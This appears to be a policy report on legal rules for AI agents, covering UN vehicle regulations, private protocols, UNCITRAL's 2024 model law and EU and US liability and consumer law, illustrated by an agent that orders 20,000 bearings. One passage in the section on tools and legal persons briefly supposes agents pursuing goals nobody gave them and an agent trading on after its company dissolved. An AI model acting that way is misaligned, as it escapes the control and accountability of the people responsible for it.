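On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, the closest existing case of common safety rules for autonomous machines. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it after sale and fit it with a device that records safety data. At the same session, the forum amended about 90 older regulations so they would make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel.

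According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules depend less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and later monitoring. That probably made agreement easier, since governments did not have to settle on one test for a technology that was still changing. It also leaves more to each approval authority's judgment, so two authorities could accept very different evidence.

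As of early December 2026, Regulation 185, the regulation for the 1958 agreement, is not in force. UN News expected it to take about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and starts the usual six-month period. The regulation will take effect on 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. The European Union casts its members' votes and could block the regulation alone, but it supported the text. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of them voted in favor.

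The United States, China and Canada are not parties to the 1958 agreement. They were among 13 countries that approved an identical text, global regulation 26, under a separate treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998). The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition, so an approval in Germany does not get a car into the American market. Its preamble recognizes each country's right to keep stricter rules. A country that votes for a regulation must start its own procedure for adopting it, but can decide not to adopt it.

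The two largest of these markets are already taking different paths. China is writing mandatory national standards that build on the global text and add more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The American road safety agency, which leads the US delegation (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), is updating its voluntary guidance instead. It will take comments on the guidance until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogs the forum's documents. The text approved in June 2026 may therefore lead to binding rules in China but only voluntary guidance in the United States.

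Still, the process was fast by the standards of trade law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes two years of intensive drafting after a decade of groundwork. If nobody blocks Regulation 185, it will take effect seven months after the vote and could bind dozens of countries. The process was also predictable, because a standing committee has more control over its own timetable than anyone has over those of 60 parliaments. In June 2024, the UN said the rules could be ready by mid-2026, as Millard (2024) reported in *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves*, and they were ready by then.

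The committee can also keep working on the text. At a meeting in October 2026, delegates discussed changes for a second phase, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs. The British delegation had found requirements with no matching method of assessment. Japan wanted to examine vehicles in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing a maneuver, because investigators may not be able to tell why such a model caused an accident. In a separate group on AI, the Netherlands proposed regulating how a manufacturer develops, tests and changes its models, so that each model update wouldn't need a new approval. That group aims to submit a formal document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

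The Dutch proposal would suit AI agents too, since their suppliers also replace the underlying models often. But general-purpose agents have no equivalent of the 1958 agreement. The speed of the vehicle system depends on a treaty that governments joined over decades, national authorities that know how to test cars, and a product that needs approval before it can be sold. Governments would first have to build something similar for software, which would require an ordinary treaty, ratified in the ordinary way.

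### Rules that companies adopt by contract

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a private business organization in Paris, writes rules that take effect when companies refer to them in a contract. Two sets are especially successful. UCP 600 governs documentary credits, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents specified documents, such as a bill of lading. Incoterms are short standard terms that determine which party arranges transport and when the risk of loss passes from seller to buyer. For example, in an "FOB Shanghai" sale, the buyer bears the risk once the goods are on board the ship.

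An ICC commission updates the rules by preparing a draft, collecting comments from its national committees and approving a final version with a starting date. Work on UCP 600 began in 2003, the ICC approved the text in October 2006, and banks started using it on 1 July 2007. They could adopt it without a legislature's permission by stating in each credit that UCP 600 applied. Banks in nearly every trading country use it, but there is no public record of when each bank or company began, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate to compare with the CISG's.

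These rules cover narrow subjects. Incoterms, for example, do not cover whether a contract exists, who owns the goods or what a buyer can claim for defects. The rules also depend on national courts to enforce the contract, and they cannot override laws that the parties have no right to waive. The people who write them mostly come from the industries that use them, which helps explain why the rules are clear and why consumers have no part in the process.

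### Private and technical rules for AI agents

For AI agents, private protocols have come first. In September 2025, Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy. The same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published a protocol for purchases through chatbots. Visa followed in October with a protocol that helps merchants distinguish an authorized shopping agent from other automated traffic. A manufacturer that received a signed mandate for at most 500 bearings could easily have caught the order for 20,000.

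The American Arbitration Association, a private organization that administers disputes, added a Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. Arbitration is a promising part of the private route because the New York Convention already obliges its 172 parties to enforce awards. But a court will enforce an award only if the companies agreed to arbitrate. When two agents accept the arbitration clause on their own, the losing company can argue that it never agreed, which again raises the question of whether an agent's actions are attributable to the company.

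Governments have also started working on standards. On 9 July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, announced a focus group on trust in AI agents. The Express Tribune's *UN digital agency launches initiative to boost trust in AI agents* (2026) reports that the group will develop frameworks to keep agents identifiable and under meaningful human oversight, especially in financial transactions and critical infrastructure. The group planned to meet first in Paris in November and then in Geneva in January. ITU focus groups prepare material for later standards, which are voluntary unless a national law requires them, so binding rules from this source are at least several steps away.

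The private protocols may reach more companies sooner, but they come from competitors. An online shop may have to support several agent protocols, each with its own way of proving who authorized a purchase, whereas UCP 600 has a single publisher and no serious rival. Companies could end up with the kind of fragmentation that harmonization is meant to reduce.

### Which rules each route can carry

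The record of these routes suggests that their fit varies across the groups of rules raised by the order for 20,000 bearings. The ratings below are judgments.

| Route | Contract and attribution | Liability for harm | Identity and payment | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc legislation | Good | Possible, but politically harder | Good | Good where the bloc has regulators |
| Uniform laws in a federation | Good | Possible | Partial | Partial, since federal law may take over |
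| Trade agreements and shared templates | Good for broad principles | Poor | Good for mutual recognition | Poor |
| Tacit acceptance | Poor | Poor | Good for technical details | Good, once a framework treaty exists |
| Rules adopted by contract | Good between the parties | Only between the parties | Good | Only as a condition of doing business |

Tacit acceptance works poorly for contract and liability law because it lets a new rule bind a country without a vote in its parliament. Governments see each draft and have time to object, but they must agree in advance that silence will count as consent. They will accept this for brake tests and data recorders, where experts mostly agree and mistakes are easy to correct. Few parliaments seem likely to let a committee in Geneva change who compensates an injured customer.

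Liability has the weakest procedures for spreading common rules. Only a bloc or a federation can pass a general liability rule that binds people who never agreed to it, and only within its own borders. Identity and payment have the strongest procedures, which makes sense because banks and merchants both gain from recognizing the same credentials, and neither has to give up a national legal tradition.

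### Whether technical standards can settle who pays

Work on protocols may miss the main problem, which is who bears the loss when something goes wrong. A standard can specify how an agent proves its identity without settling who pays for a delivery of bearings that nobody wants. Similarly, the UN vehicle rules specify how a manufacturer must demonstrate safety but leave compensation after a crash to national law. Unclear legal responsibility is also among the challenges listed in a British paper on approving the driving system separately from the vehicle, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs.

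The objection is right about a standard on its own, but a contract can attach a financial consequence to a standard. Payment companies have done this on a large scale. American card networks changed their rules when they introduced chip cards. From October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card generally fell on whichever side had not adopted the chip technology, so the shop's side paid if the shop still used an old terminal. Congress did not have to pass a law, because banks and merchants had already accepted the networks' rules by contract. Incoterms likewise determine which company bears the loss when a container falls into the sea.

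An agent payment network's contract could likewise assign losses according to the buyer's signed mandate. If the pump maker's mandate had a limit of 500 bearings and the bearing manufacturer's agent accepted an order for 20,000, the manufacturer would bear the loss. If the mandate had no limit, the pump maker would pay. The mandate would also help a court in a country where no such contract applied, since the judge could see what the buyer had authorized and what the seller had been able to check.

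These rules apply only to the companies that have signed up to them. Suppose the manufacturer turned away a regular customer that night because its machines were busy with the 20,000 bearings, and the customer's production line stopped. That customer never joined the payment network, so its own contracts and national law determine whether it can recover anything, and from whom.

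## Contract rules for automated systems: the UNCITRAL model law of 2024

Where no private protocol applies, national contract law has to settle disputes over what AI agents do. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, finalized in July 2024, offers legislatures common rules for such disputes. It has ten short articles, one of them optional. The model law makes it fairly clear whose order it was in the dispute over the 20,000 bearings, but it leaves most other questions to each country's courts, in several cases because the delegates could not agree.

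### From work programme to finished text

The project goes back to 2018, when Czechia proposed that UNCITRAL's secretariat follow legal developments on AI and smart contracts (programs that carry out all or part of a contract automatically). UNCITRAL put automated contracting on its work programme in 2021. In April 2022, its working group on electronic commerce first discussed what the subject should include. That summer, UNCITRAL asked the group to compile and revise the relevant provisions of older texts before considering new ones.

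The working group worked on the project at three one-week sessions, in autumn 2022, April 2023 and October 2023. It wrote general principles first, and asked the secretariat to turn them into legislation only at the last session. UNCITRAL reviewed the result article by article in the summer of 2024, made substantial changes and finalized the law by consensus on 11 July. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote on 4 December, recommends that all states consider the model law when they revise their electronic commerce laws.

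Drafting took two years from when the working group received the task, compared with six for the 2022 model law on identity management. The delegates probably saved time by reusing existing wording and by being willing to drop rules they disagreed on.

### Coverage and validity

Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Both companies' agents qualify. Because of the word "necessary", a firm cannot take its agent outside the law by having an employee review some of the orders. The definition covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones. It therefore includes a simple program that reorders bearings when stock runs low, as well as an agent built on a language model.

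The text never mentions artificial intelligence. In its guide to enactment, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the drafters also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision", which might imply that software has a will of its own.

Article 2 applies the law to every stage of a contract, from negotiation to termination. It covers domestic and international deals, and consumers as well as companies. Any other law on how people may design or use automated systems takes precedence over it. If the pump maker's country required an employee to confirm every purchase above a certain value, that requirement would prevail. The model law has no choice-of-law rule, so if only the manufacturer's country has enacted it, a court must first decide which country's law governs the sale, and the model law may not apply.

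Under Articles 3 and 4, judges interpreting the model law must consider its international origin and the need for uniformity, as they must under the CISG. The articles also make clear that nobody has to use an automated system or a particular technology.

Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that led to it. This rules out the pump maker's simplest defense, that nobody there agreed to anything. The court can still set the order aside for another reason, such as a mistake. An optional paragraph gives the same protection to contracts that people make and machines perform. Some delegates wanted it for smart contracts, while others feared it would cast doubt on a practice that was already legal in their countries.

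Article 6 protects contracts whose terms are in computer code or depend on changing data. If the two agents had tied the price of the bearings to a daily steel index, the pump maker could not challenge the contract for that reason alone. A judge would still have to use national rules on evidence and interpretation to work out what any code meant.

### Whose order it was

Article 7 governs attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, perhaps in a framework contract or by accepting a trading platform's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The pump maker used its agent to buy parts, so the order is the pump maker's. For the same reason, the acceptance is the manufacturer's. The company that developed the AI model was not using it to trade in bearings, so neither action is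 the developer's. Under article 7(3), the pump maker can't avoid this result by showing that the quantity was unexpected.

The rule is harder to apply if a purchasing service runs one agent for 50 manufacturers. UNCITRAL's guide advises courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, along with the contract's purpose and the customs of the trade. These factors conflict here because the service controls the settings but the pump maker gets the bearings. Agency law still applies, so a court could attribute the order to the service and then hold that the service was buying for the pump maker.

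Delegates knew the phrase "for that purpose" was unclear. According to UNCITRAL's report on the 2024 session, some took it to mean automated contracting in general, but others thought stating this would make attribution depend on the user's intentions. If it instead meant carrying out the particular action, the rule would be circular. The delegates kept the phrase and left the explanation to the guide.

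Article 7 only links an action to a person instead of to the machine. It does not help a court decide whether a message came from the pump maker's system or from an impostor. It also leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law, so a judge who had only this article could hold that the order was the pump maker's, but not that the pump maker must pay for 20,000 bearings.

### An order that nobody expected

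The optional article 8 goes further. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it prevents the manufacturer from relying on the order if the pump maker could not reasonably have expected the order and the manufacturer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the pump maker did not expect it.

The first condition requires more than surprise. A court would consider the type of transaction, the companies' past dealings and perhaps what the pump maker had learned about how its agent worked. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that leads to a contract the party would have refused or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. An order for a hundred times too many parts should qualify, unless the agent had made similar errors before and the pump maker had kept using it.

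The second condition is more difficult because the manufacturer may have processed the order without anyone seeing it. The court would then ask what a reasonable person in the manufacturer's position would have known. If the pump maker had bought about 200 bearings a month for years, an order for 20,000 should have looked wrong. The same order from a new customer might not have. But neither the article nor the guide settles whether a company that sells by machine must program the machine to check for strange quantities. One judge could decide that a seller who takes people out of the process has to build in such a check, while another could decide that a seller can't be expected to notice a mistake in an order that no person saw.

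The idea behind article 8 comes from a dissenting opinion in a Singapore case, *B2C2 v Quoine*. In 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in February 2020, by four votes to one. The majority looked at what the programmer who set B2C2's prices had known, and the programmer had not known that anyone would trade at them by mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. The pump maker would probably have to keep the bearings under the majority's approach, but would have a good chance of not having to under the dissenting judge's.

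Even if article 8 applies, it may not end the dispute. According to the guide, a court could use it to reject the whole contract or only a particular term. If the court rejects only the quantity, the text does not replace it with 200. The article also does not determine who pays for the steel that the manufacturer bought overnight, or which side must prove what the manufacturer should have known. In a country that omits article 8, the court would apply its ordinary law of mistake.

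### Errors with other causes

Article 14 of the Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 lets a person who makes a typing error while dealing with another party's automated system withdraw the mistaken part of the message if the system offered no chance to correct it. The person must give notice as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the goods. UNCITRAL suggests that states enacting the 2024 model law consider adding this rule.

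The rule a court would use therefore depends on what caused the wrong quantity. The outcomes below assume that a country has enacted the typing-error rule and all of the 2024 law, including article 8.

| What went wrong | Applicable rule | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An employee typed two extra zeros on the manufacturer's automated sales site | Article 14 of the convention | The pump maker can withdraw the quantity if the site had no correction step |
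| An employee typed two extra zeros into the pump maker's own agent | National law of mistake | Depends on the country |
| The agent itself produced the wrong number | Articles 7 and 8 of the model law | The order is the pump maker's, but the manufacturer can't rely on it if it should have noticed the error |
| An intruder changed the number in the agent's message | Article 8, and national law on forged messages | Depends on what the manufacturer should have noticed and on who the law treats as the sender |
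| The agent ordered on a platform whose rules cancel abnormal trades | The platform's rules | The platform cancels the order |

The difference between the first two cases is hard to justify. The employee makes the same error in both, but article 14 covers only errors made in another party's system, and UNCITRAL's guide excludes typing errors from article 8. As more firms give instructions to their own agents instead of filling in a supplier's form, the second case will probably become the more common one.

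### What the delegates left out

The working group had prepared a draft article on how to establish what a party knew or intended when its system acted. An early suggestion was to look at the system's programming and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. Critics replied that parties seldom have information about the design of a system that somebody else runs, and that courts could identify the relevant facts themselves. UNCITRAL deleted the article in 2024, although it addressed the problem that article 8 now raises about the manufacturer's knowledge.

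UNCITRAL nearly dropped Article 8 as well. Some delegates considered it unworkable and a threat to basic principles of contract law, and pointed out that companies' own agreements usually cover unexpected actions. Others thought it would give businesses more confidence in automated systems. UNCITRAL kept it as an optional provision because various countries still did not accept its principle.

The delegates also dropped two proposed duties. The first would have made companies disclose information about their systems, such as who had deployed them or whether they had malfunctioned. Article 9 instead only preserves disclosure duties in other laws. The second would have made the operator ensure that a system complied with the law. Because the operator is often a third party, the delegates replaced this duty with article 10, under which using an automated system is no excuse for breaking a rule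 of law or a contract. The pump maker, for example, can't refuse to pay just because its software placed the order.

The model law does not deal with the companies that supply automated systems either. To get its money back from the firm that sold it the agent, the pump maker has to rely on its contract with that firm and on national liability law.

Paul Stephan criticized international drafters for hiding their disagreements behind vague wording. That criticism applies to the model law's phrase "the person who uses the system for that purpose", but much of the text explicitly identifies what it leaves to national law. Leaving these matters out makes it easier for a legislature to enact the law without disturbing its own rules on mistake, but enactment will bring countries' results closer together only on validity and attribution.

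### Two forerunners and a largely shared answer

The rule on validity is older than today's AI agents. Section 14 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. It also covers contracts between a person and an electronic agent, and it leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law.

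Article 12 of the 2005 Electronic Communications Convention bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because nobody reviewed each of the machine's actions or the resulting contract. The convention calls such a machine an "automated message system" rather than an electronic agent, but its definition repeats much of the American wording. Article 5 of the 2024 law extends the protection to individual steps, such as an offer or a notice of termination.

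The 2024 law's attribution rule comes from Article 13 of the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which treats a message as a company's own if it came from a system that the company, or someone acting for it, programmed to run automatically. The 2024 law refers instead to the person who uses the system, because many companies now trade through software that others program and operate.

Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the earlier UNCITRAL texts do not adequately address AI's autonomy and that the 2024 law is meant to fill the gap. This is fair for attribution and unexpected actions. The gap is small for validity, because neither section 14 nor article 12 depends on how predictable the software is. A court could have used either to reject the argument that the order for 20,000 bearings was void because no person had seen it.

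Many states already agree on that part of the answer, including the 46 that have joined the 2005 convention or enacted its substantive provisions. The United States has done neither, but its uniform act and the federal statute of 2000 contain similar rules.

The evidence on attribution is weaker. Most of the jurisdictions in the ICLRC's comparison had no specific rule, and UNCITRAL (2026) acknowledges that states have not widely enacted the parts of the 1996 article that allocate the risk of a false or mistaken message. Even without a specific rule, though, a judge would probably treat the pump maker's agent like any other equipment the company uses to do business, and attribute the order to the company. Countries may agree more than their statutes show, but nobody can measure how much until courts decide such cases.

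Legal systems have no comparable common ground on unexpected actions. Most have some remedy for a serious mistake, but they disagree about when a party can use it.

### Tool, agent or legal person

According to its guide, the model law treats automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, argued similarly in 2026 that an AI agent is its user's tool and not an agent in the legal sense. In American law, agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and the agent owes duties to the principal, but software can't consent or owe duties. The restatement, published in 2006, already treated computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

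Other scholars would apply agency law anyway. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that agency law explains contracts made by software better than treating the software as a tool does. Agency law is attractive because it has rules on authority. If a human buyer with permission to order up to 500 bearings orders 20,000, the employer is normally bound only if it gave the seller reason to believe that the buyer had wider authority, or if it later approves the order. Applying these rules to software would give the pump maker a defense that article 7 does not provide.

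The two approaches may often lead to the same result. A court applying agency law would ask what the manufacturer could reasonably believe about the agent's authority, while a court applying article 8 would ask what the manufacturer could reasonably be expected to know about the pump maker's expectations. An order that is obviously far too large would count against the manufacturer under both. The results would differ more in countries that enact the model law without article 8, where the pump maker could rely only on the law of mistake.

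Agency law also lets a seller claim damages from a human agent who had no authority, but a program has no money to pay them. Legal personality could solve this problem if the law required each AI system to have assets or insurance. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law. Without compulsory assets or insurance, the status would mainly help the companies behind the systems, since the seller would be left with a claim against a system that couldn't pay.

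UNCITRAL's delegates avoided this debate where they could. They rejected a proposal to refer in article 7 to the person "on whose behalf the system is used", partly because that wording might create uncertainty about the law of agency.

Treating the agent as a tool seems better for an ordinary purchase, because the manufacturer then has a company to pursue and the pump maker has a reason to limit what its agent can order. It works less well when agents pursue goals nobody gave them, which *How to Count AIs* says may happen. Article 7 also assumes that somebody is using the system. If a company dissolved and its agent went on trading from a rented server, a court might have nobody to attribute the contracts to.

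### Enactment so far and the work decided in 2026

No state appears to have enacted the model law as of early December 2026. UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September has no column for it, and all the enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) reported for 2025 were of other texts. These records may not include a recent law. Less than two and a half years have passed since UNCITRAL finalized the text, so the lack of enactments is only weak evidence that states will ignore it.

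Companies may be able to use some of its ideas sooner. UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (May 2026) reports that the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for law reform, invited UNCITRAL to jointly develop model contract terms for automated contracting. In July, UNCITRAL told its secretariat to work with the institute and other expert organizations on these terms, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026).

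Model terms suit this law unusually well because articles 7 and 8 both give priority to what the parties have agreed. The pump maker and its regular suppliers could agree that no order above 500 bearings counts until an employee confirms it. That would prevent the dispute over the 20,000 bearings, whether or not either country had enacted the model law. The terms would be less useful to two agents that had never dealt with each other. Delegates understood that companies used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals and on platforms with their own rules, but they expected AI to spread it to transactions with no framework agreed in advance.

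UNCITRAL is also preparing to merge its texts on electronic commerce. A draft from May 2026 combines provisions from the 2005 convention and five model laws, including the 2024 one. It places article 8 next to the rule on typing errors, and its notes suggest that the attribution rule could also apply to automated messages outside contracts. In July, states supported continuing this work, according to the ICLRC, which considers it too early to settle the form and scope of the result.

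A merged text could lead more countries to adopt the rules on automated contracting, as the Commonwealth's combined model law might. Until it is finished, though, governments have a reason to wait before adopting them. The secretariat proposed sending the draft to the working group on electronic commerce, which still has to finish a separate project on contracts for supplying data.

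## Liability, consumer and safety rules for AI agents at the end of 2026

Even in a country that enacts the Model Law on Automated Contracting, other national laws decide whether the supplier of the pump maker's agent must share the loss, what the supplier must tell its customers, and which tests the agent should have passed. Few governments have written such rules specifically for agents, and most rely on older laws about defective products, consumer sales or AI in general.

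Many of these laws protect only consumers, so suppose a second buyer, a cyclist, asks a shopping agent for two wheel bearings and the agent orders 200.

### Who pays when an agent causes loss

The European Union has gone furthest in holding software companies liable without proof of fault. Its new Product Liability Directive, passed in October 2024, requires the 27 member states to adopt its rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that reach the market after that date. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence after a court order, the court must presume that the product was defective.

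The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The cyclist can claim if an agent that controls the heating burns down the house, or if an agent deletes the family photographs. But neither buyer can claim for a bad purchase, because the directive does not cover money spent on 198 unwanted bearings, and companies can't claim under it at all.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. Under it, courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and would often have presumed that a provider's breach of duty caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on 27 national laws. The proposal would have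 helped the pump maker little, since its disclosure rule did not cover software that buys machine parts.

In the United States, such claims mostly fall under state law, and product liability law in most states does not cover purely financial loss. Whether software counts as a product is also less settled than in Europe. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead in May 2025, but that case concerned a teenager's death rather than purely financial loss.

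California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. Utah's consumer law has similarly prevented companies since 2024 from excusing a misleading statement by blaming generative AI.

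In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the court held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the person accessing Amazon's systems. The court was interpreting a statute against computer hacking, so its ruling does not determine who pays for a mistaken order.

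A Chinese court and a Canadian tribunal have reached different results on whether a company is liable for what its chatbot says. In the Chinese case, a user sued after a chatbot gave wrong information about a university and promised 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim in a decision reported in January 2026. It held that AI is not a legal subject, that the promise was not the company's own, and that the user had to prove fault because the chatbot was a service, not a product. In 2024, the Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The facts differ, since Air Canada's chatbot was helping to sell the airline's own tickets, but companies could reasonably draw opposite lessons from the two cases.

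South Korea and Japan have strict product liability statutes that define a product as movable property, so they cover a defective robot more clearly than an agent that runs on a remote server. Singapore has no general statute of this kind, so a buyer there would rely mainly on contract and negligence law.

Russia has only begun to consider liability for AI agents. A draft national strategy on digital platforms, from the economic development ministry, would let users delegate tasks to agents, such as finding and buying goods on an online marketplace. Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that the government would have to set rules for identifying the program, its operator and the person it acts for, and for dividing liability for any damage. The draft does not yet settle who would be liable. The government would test these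 rules in an "experimental legal regime" before changing general legislation.

Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is considering a more radical answer. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company, that an AI agent would run day to day. Delaware's secretary of state is developing the idea with Norm Ai, a legal AI firm, and wrote in *Fortune* with the firm's chief executive that "the answer is to wrap AI in legal form". The secretary of state plans to test the idea first in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under close supervision.

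If the owners of such a company had limited liability, its value to the bearing manufacturer would depend on how much capital or insurance the law required. The same would be true of the "electronic persons" that the European Parliament suggested in 2017.

### What consumers must be told and what they can undo

Disclosure rules are more alike than liability rules. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are AI, unless that is obvious. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning AI in sensitive fields such as health care and lending. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. California prohibits companies from using a bot to promote a sale while misleading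 the customer about whether it is human.

These rules do little for the pump maker, because no person is there to read the notice when two agents negotiate with each other. The cyclist already knows she is using AI, but she needs to know what her agent may do without asking her and who is paying it.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, addresses both points. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add new rules for digital markets. Article 26 covers any business that offers consumers an automated system able to conclude contracts, with an exception for financial services. According to Legal 500, the consumer must choose on first use between three settings:

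- confirming every contract
- confirming only contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, such as a price limit
- confirming none

If the cyclist had told her agent to ask before spending more than €50, it would have had to stop before buying 200 bearings at €5 each. It would also have had to show her the key information about the purchase before she agreed.

The rule on conflicts of interest is stricter. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore shop alone, while one funded by commissions would have to stop at each affected purchase. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides already call for disclosing such payments, but they do not require the agent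 to get confirmation.

The proposal also relaxes some information duties when both sides of a deal are automated. This makes sense for notices nobody would read, but it removes information where people are paying the least attention. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects on which it is still unclear whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough.

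A breach of these rules would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The effect could reach well beyond Europe, because the directive that the act would replace already applies to traders outside the EU that target consumers in it, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

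None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The AI Act took over three years from proposal to entry into force, while the 2026 law amending it took eight months. Article 26 would start to apply in early 2031 at the first pace and in mid-2028 at the second. The earlier date looks optimistic because the amending law had an urgent deadline and a narrower scope.

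Until then, rules on returning goods probably matter more to the cyclist than any AI law. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. In China, South Korea and Russia, the general period is seven days after delivery. Japan allows eight, but a seller can exclude returns by saying so clearly in its advertising. The United States and Singapore have no general right to return goods bought online. The recitals to the Digital Fairness Act state that using an agent does not waive consumer rights, even if the agent acts alone. So a cyclist in the EU could return the bearings, perhaps paying the postage, while one in the United States would depend on the shop's returns policy. The pump maker has no such right in the EU because it is a business.

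### Testing and human oversight

The AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. Systems for purposes such as hiring, education, border control or access to essential services are high-risk, and so are some safety components of products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, test the systems, keep records and make sure people can oversee them. These rules would normally cover an agent that sorts job applications, but would not cover one that buys bearings, even if its orders are large.

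Even the high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

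Systems already on sale get a further concession. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone high-risk system that reaches the EU market before the December 2027 date falls under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterward, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. This exception is hard to apply to agents, because a hiring agent could behave quite differently after its supplier replaces the underlying model, even if its name and purpose stay the same. The exception will soon lapse for most agents if regulators treat a new model as a substantial modification, but could last for years if they don't.

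The amended act makes the AI Office, a part of the Commission, the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. The office would therefore usually supervise a shopping agent that a large AI company built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise one that a small firm built on the same model. The office can inspect premises, demand explanations of a system and impose fines.

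The EU already regulates the models themselves. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train is in this group. For ordinary commerce, the EU therefore requires tests of the most powerful models but not of the finished purchasing agent. Testing only the model could miss the cause of the error in the pump maker's order, which could be the way somebody connected the model to a stock database.

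No US federal statute requires tests of AI agents in general. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which will apply from January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. Both laws, like the EU's rules on general-purpose models, address catastrophic risks rather than mistaken purchases.

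The federal government has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so companies have to keep complying with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

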